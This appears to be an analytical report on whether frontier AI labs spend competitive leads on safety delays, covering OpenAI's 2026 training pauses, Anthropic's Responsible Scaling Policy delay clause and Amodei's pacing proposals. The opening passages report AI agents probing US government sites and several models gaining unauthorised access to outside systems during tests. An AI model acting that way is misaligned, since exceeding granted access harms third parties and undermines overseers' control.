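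OpenAI set no end date for this pause, which was to last until the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap and then carried out more attacks on its own systems. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Anthropic had meanwhile slowed some of its work after several of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. Anthropic was responding to its own failures, so these steps aren't evidence that OpenAI's example persuaded it.

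A pause may also help a company keep staff who are frightened of what they are building, despite the worry that engineers will leave a company that stops. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August measures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought both companies were racing irresponsibly.

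### How much of a lead each developer spent

| Case | What the developer delayed | Length of delay | Its lead at the start | What competitors did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full public release | 9 months | About 6 months | Copied it and built larger models |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public release | 7 months | Up to 19 months, in hindsight | Google rushed to answer ChatGPT |
| Claude, 2022–23 | Public release | About 6 months | Probably none over OpenAI | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
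| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | 2 months | At least 2 months | OpenAI released a weaker model |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | None visible | Anthropic prepared its next release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | All training of its top models | Up to 11 days | None visible | Anthropic paused some training |

The delays of several months all affected release. The two pauses in training together lasted less than four weeks, apart from the one large run. No developer in the table stopped training for months because it believed it was ahead, as burning the lead would require. OpenAI came closest to having that opportunity with GPT-4, and it had forecasts suggesting that a longer delay would help.

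OpenAI stopped training when it was about level with Anthropic and had no visible lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no lead takes no precautions, so OpenAI was more careful than the model predicts. A dangerous incident seems to have mattered more than OpenAI's position in the race. The incidents also gave it commercial reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

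More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 arguing that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI was still among the leaders in November after a two-week pause, which suggests that the claim is too strong for a pause that short. But the effect of a two-week delay is hard to detect when companies release models every couple of months, and the effect of a six-month delay would be much larger. The US government did not support slowing down. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "the Chinese won't pause", and President Trump said later that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

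The table may leave out some cases, because outsiders learn about a delay only if someone discloses it. Companies also have a reason to describe ordinary testing as a sacrifice for safety. All developers test and adjust a model before selling it, so only part of the seven months before GPT-4's release was extra caution.

Short pauses would do little to reduce the risks that worry supporters of spending a lead on safety. Like Gan's model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed. It assumes that each extra month of safety research removes 8.3% of the danger still to come. At that rate, two extra weeks would lower the chance of catastrophe only to between 73% and 74%. The model allows up to 12 months of delay in total, the estimated time a rival would need to catch up.

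Three-quarters of the danger in this model falls in the last three months. A developer could wait until the fifteenth month to spend its lead and still get most of the benefit, but it would have to recognise when that month had arrived. OpenAI held back GPT-2 about three years before it released ChatGPT, which suggests that a developer could easily pause too early.

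## Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead

A developer is less likely to pause too early, or not at all, if it decides in advance what would make it pause. Anthropic has tried to do this since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and added a promise to delay its work if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and close to a dangerous stage. This is probably the clearest written commitment by any frontier developer to use its lead for safety.

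### How the promise to pause became conditional

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if its models became able to do certain dangerous things. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the danger level or the stricter safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause development. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

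Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old version had achieved some of its aims. It had led the company to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had reached a danger level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial might have settled the question, but there were stronger models by the time such a trial ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security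 against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The current version of the policy (2026) explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

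This argument is strongest against a pause with no end date, which could leave a careful company permanently far behind. It is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, since OpenAI paused for that long twice in 2026 and remained among the leaders. The old policy had no time limit, though, so a company that couldn't build the required safeguards might have had to stop for years.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky also thinks a voluntary policy can be useful without being impossible to change, because governments can more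 easily require a precaution that several companies already take.

A critic who replied to Karnofsky online remembered the old policy differently. The critic said that in almost every conversation they had with Anthropic employees about the policy, the employees called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If outsiders believed this, some may have supported Anthropic or gone to work there because of a promise that was weaker than they thought. The change also makes the new promise less believable, because Anthropic dropped the old one before it required the company to stop, and could do the same with the new one.

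### What Anthropic promises in Appendix A

Anthropic's promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors. A "highly capable" model there means one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
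| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Anything else, including a close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic can cross its research threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

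Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose compute and better methods each normally make training three times as effective in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster but other sources of progress slowed by as much, since the trend might continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

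The condition about competitors may be even harder to apply. Anthropic needs "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", but a competitor can keep a strong model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether the clause applies, and it has not promised to delay when it is unsure.

It also takes less evidence to end a delay than to start one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead to start, but the promise lapses when it merely stops believing that the lead is significant. It gives no number of months for "soon" or "significant". If its competitors keep their pace,

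longest delay in development = usable lead − shortest lead that still counts as significant.

If Anthropic had a six-month lead, and the shortest lead that counted as significant were three months, it would delay for at most three months. With a three-month lead, it wouldn't have to delay at all. Anthropic has promised to delay only while it remains comfortably ahead, whereas in Alexander's version of Plan C the careful companies wait until just before a less careful one would overtake them.

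Delaying only deployment might not shrink the lead, but it would do little about the risks from using the model inside the company.

The promise is weakest in the case in the table's last row, a close race with a careless competitor. A company is most tempted to skip precautions in that situation, yet Anthropic leaves itself free to decide case by case. This follows from its collective action argument, but it also means the promise applies mainly when Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying.

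### Who decides whether the promise applies

Anthropic itself decides whether to delay. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions about risk and any resulting development plans. The board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

If Anthropic thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because competitors' models are also dangerous, its risk report must cover what it knows about those competitors. If that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report. At least one outside organisation must also review any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model and publish its comments.

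So Anthropic would find it awkward to use competitors as an excuse without evidence. But a reviewer can only object, not order a delay, and one who has seen only Anthropic's records can't tell how far behind OpenAI is.

### The threshold decision of November 2026

Before it could sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

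Anthropic had not based this decision on its current models. In a document dated the day before, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading.

Counting expected acceleration makes sense, because a company that waits for test scores to confirm a faster pace will act after the research has happened. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the November decision, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them.

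Meeting the threshold isn't enough to trigger the promise to delay, which also requires that Anthropic has built or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Mythos 5.2 apparently didn't qualify. A model due in early 2027 might, but Anthropic hasn't said which model it had in mind.

Anthropic also does not appear to have said publicly that it had a significant lead. The statements that Zinner quotes concern its own rate of progress, and the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which would be hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The clause therefore probably did not apply in November, though Anthropic has not publicly ruled out that it did.

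The wording had not changed in the meantime. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and on 12 November the newest item Zinner found on Anthropic's policy page was the company's August risk report.

### Amodei on leading and on speeding up the field

Anthropic slowed some of its work that month anyway. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to bring this about and listed what Anthropic was doing in the meantime.

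In the second essay, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls for a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy.

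Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument for leading is therefore different from the argument for spending a lead on safety. A company that leads by example needs competitors close enough to care what it does, while one that plans to stop and do safety work needs them far behind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a race to raise safety standards, and so draws competitors into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think getting others to match them is worth the extra speed. He also discusses Amodei's footnote conceding that a company in second place can still set an example, if less powerfully. If that's right, Anthropic could get much of the benefit without trying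 to be first. Amodei's recruiting story supports this, since candidates can choose a company for its careful practices whether or not it has the best model.

### Laws that would slow every company

Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that they would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and the government could block its training or use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability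 levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period shows why Amodei wants a law. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch. If only Alder has to wait before using each new model for research, its lead shrinks each time. If both have to wait equally long, Alder stays about three months ahead and both get more time for safety work. A law could therefore slow the leaders even when none of them has a lead to spend.

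Outside evaluators at every frontier company could also confirm that no competitor was close to a highly capable model, which would help Anthropic apply its promise to delay. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but this evidence would have to come from its competitors. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, though he still thinks a law is needed to make competitors give evaluators access.

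American law wouldn't slow Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants tighter export controls as well as talks with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### What Anthropic held back, and until when

Most of the restrictions that Anthropic announced on 30 November have no fixed end date.

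| What Anthropic held back | Until when |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest, instead of November 2026 |
| Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | No date announced |

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year, by contrast, followed failures.

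The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. Moving those people may matter more than the delay, since a company can delay a training run and have its best researchers spend the extra weeks making the run more powerful.

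*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause in releases. The pause had done Anthropic little harm by the end of November, because the company had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. It will do more harm if competitors release better models before Anthropic has improved its filters.

The 14-day wait is the most novel measure because it limits the use of a new model for AI research inside the company. Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos Preview while it was restricted, but they will now have to wait two weeks before using each new frontier model for anything other than safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

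Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. However, many things can move a share price, and six weeks is a short delay.

### How much time these measures buy

Two weeks is far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate almost beyond words. Suppose there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each two-week delay, the world would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

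The real gain would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does, researchers get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in seven with the new one. Each 14-day wait would then set Anthropic back seven days, and six waits would set it back 42.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with a more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

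| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. In practice, a company could weaken such a rule by arguing that its latest model was not much more capable than the one before.

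The six-week delay in pretraining does even less by this measure. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the researchers can use whatever they have learned since November.

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. If the next Claude arrives six weeks late, a competitor may have the best model for those six weeks and win customers with it, even though dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as before. However, Lifland's estimate leaves out what Anthropic did with the delay. Better security makes it harder to steal the weights of a later, more dangerous model, so it protects whatever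 lead the company has then.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, and prefers to limit how much compute companies can use for AI research. Amodei's capability thresholds would require regulators to judge whether a particular model was safe enough, and Lifland expects disputes over those judgments while risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic's trouble defining its own research threshold supports this objection. A compute limit would at least be a number, although inspectors would have to decide which computing counted as research.

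Their larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

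### How far ahead Anthropic is likely to be

Anthropic usually expects American companies to be at most a "few months" apart, in Amodei's words, and Anthropic may not be the one in front. A critical essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Epoch AI's scores from April also showed a close race.

A lead of under a month would hardly count as significant, so Anthropic's promise to delay would never take effect. Even with a three-month lead, the six-week pretraining delay would use up half of it. The promise would matter most if Anthropic's use of its own models gave it a much larger lead, but the company would then need to see that lead clearly while its competitors kept their best models private.
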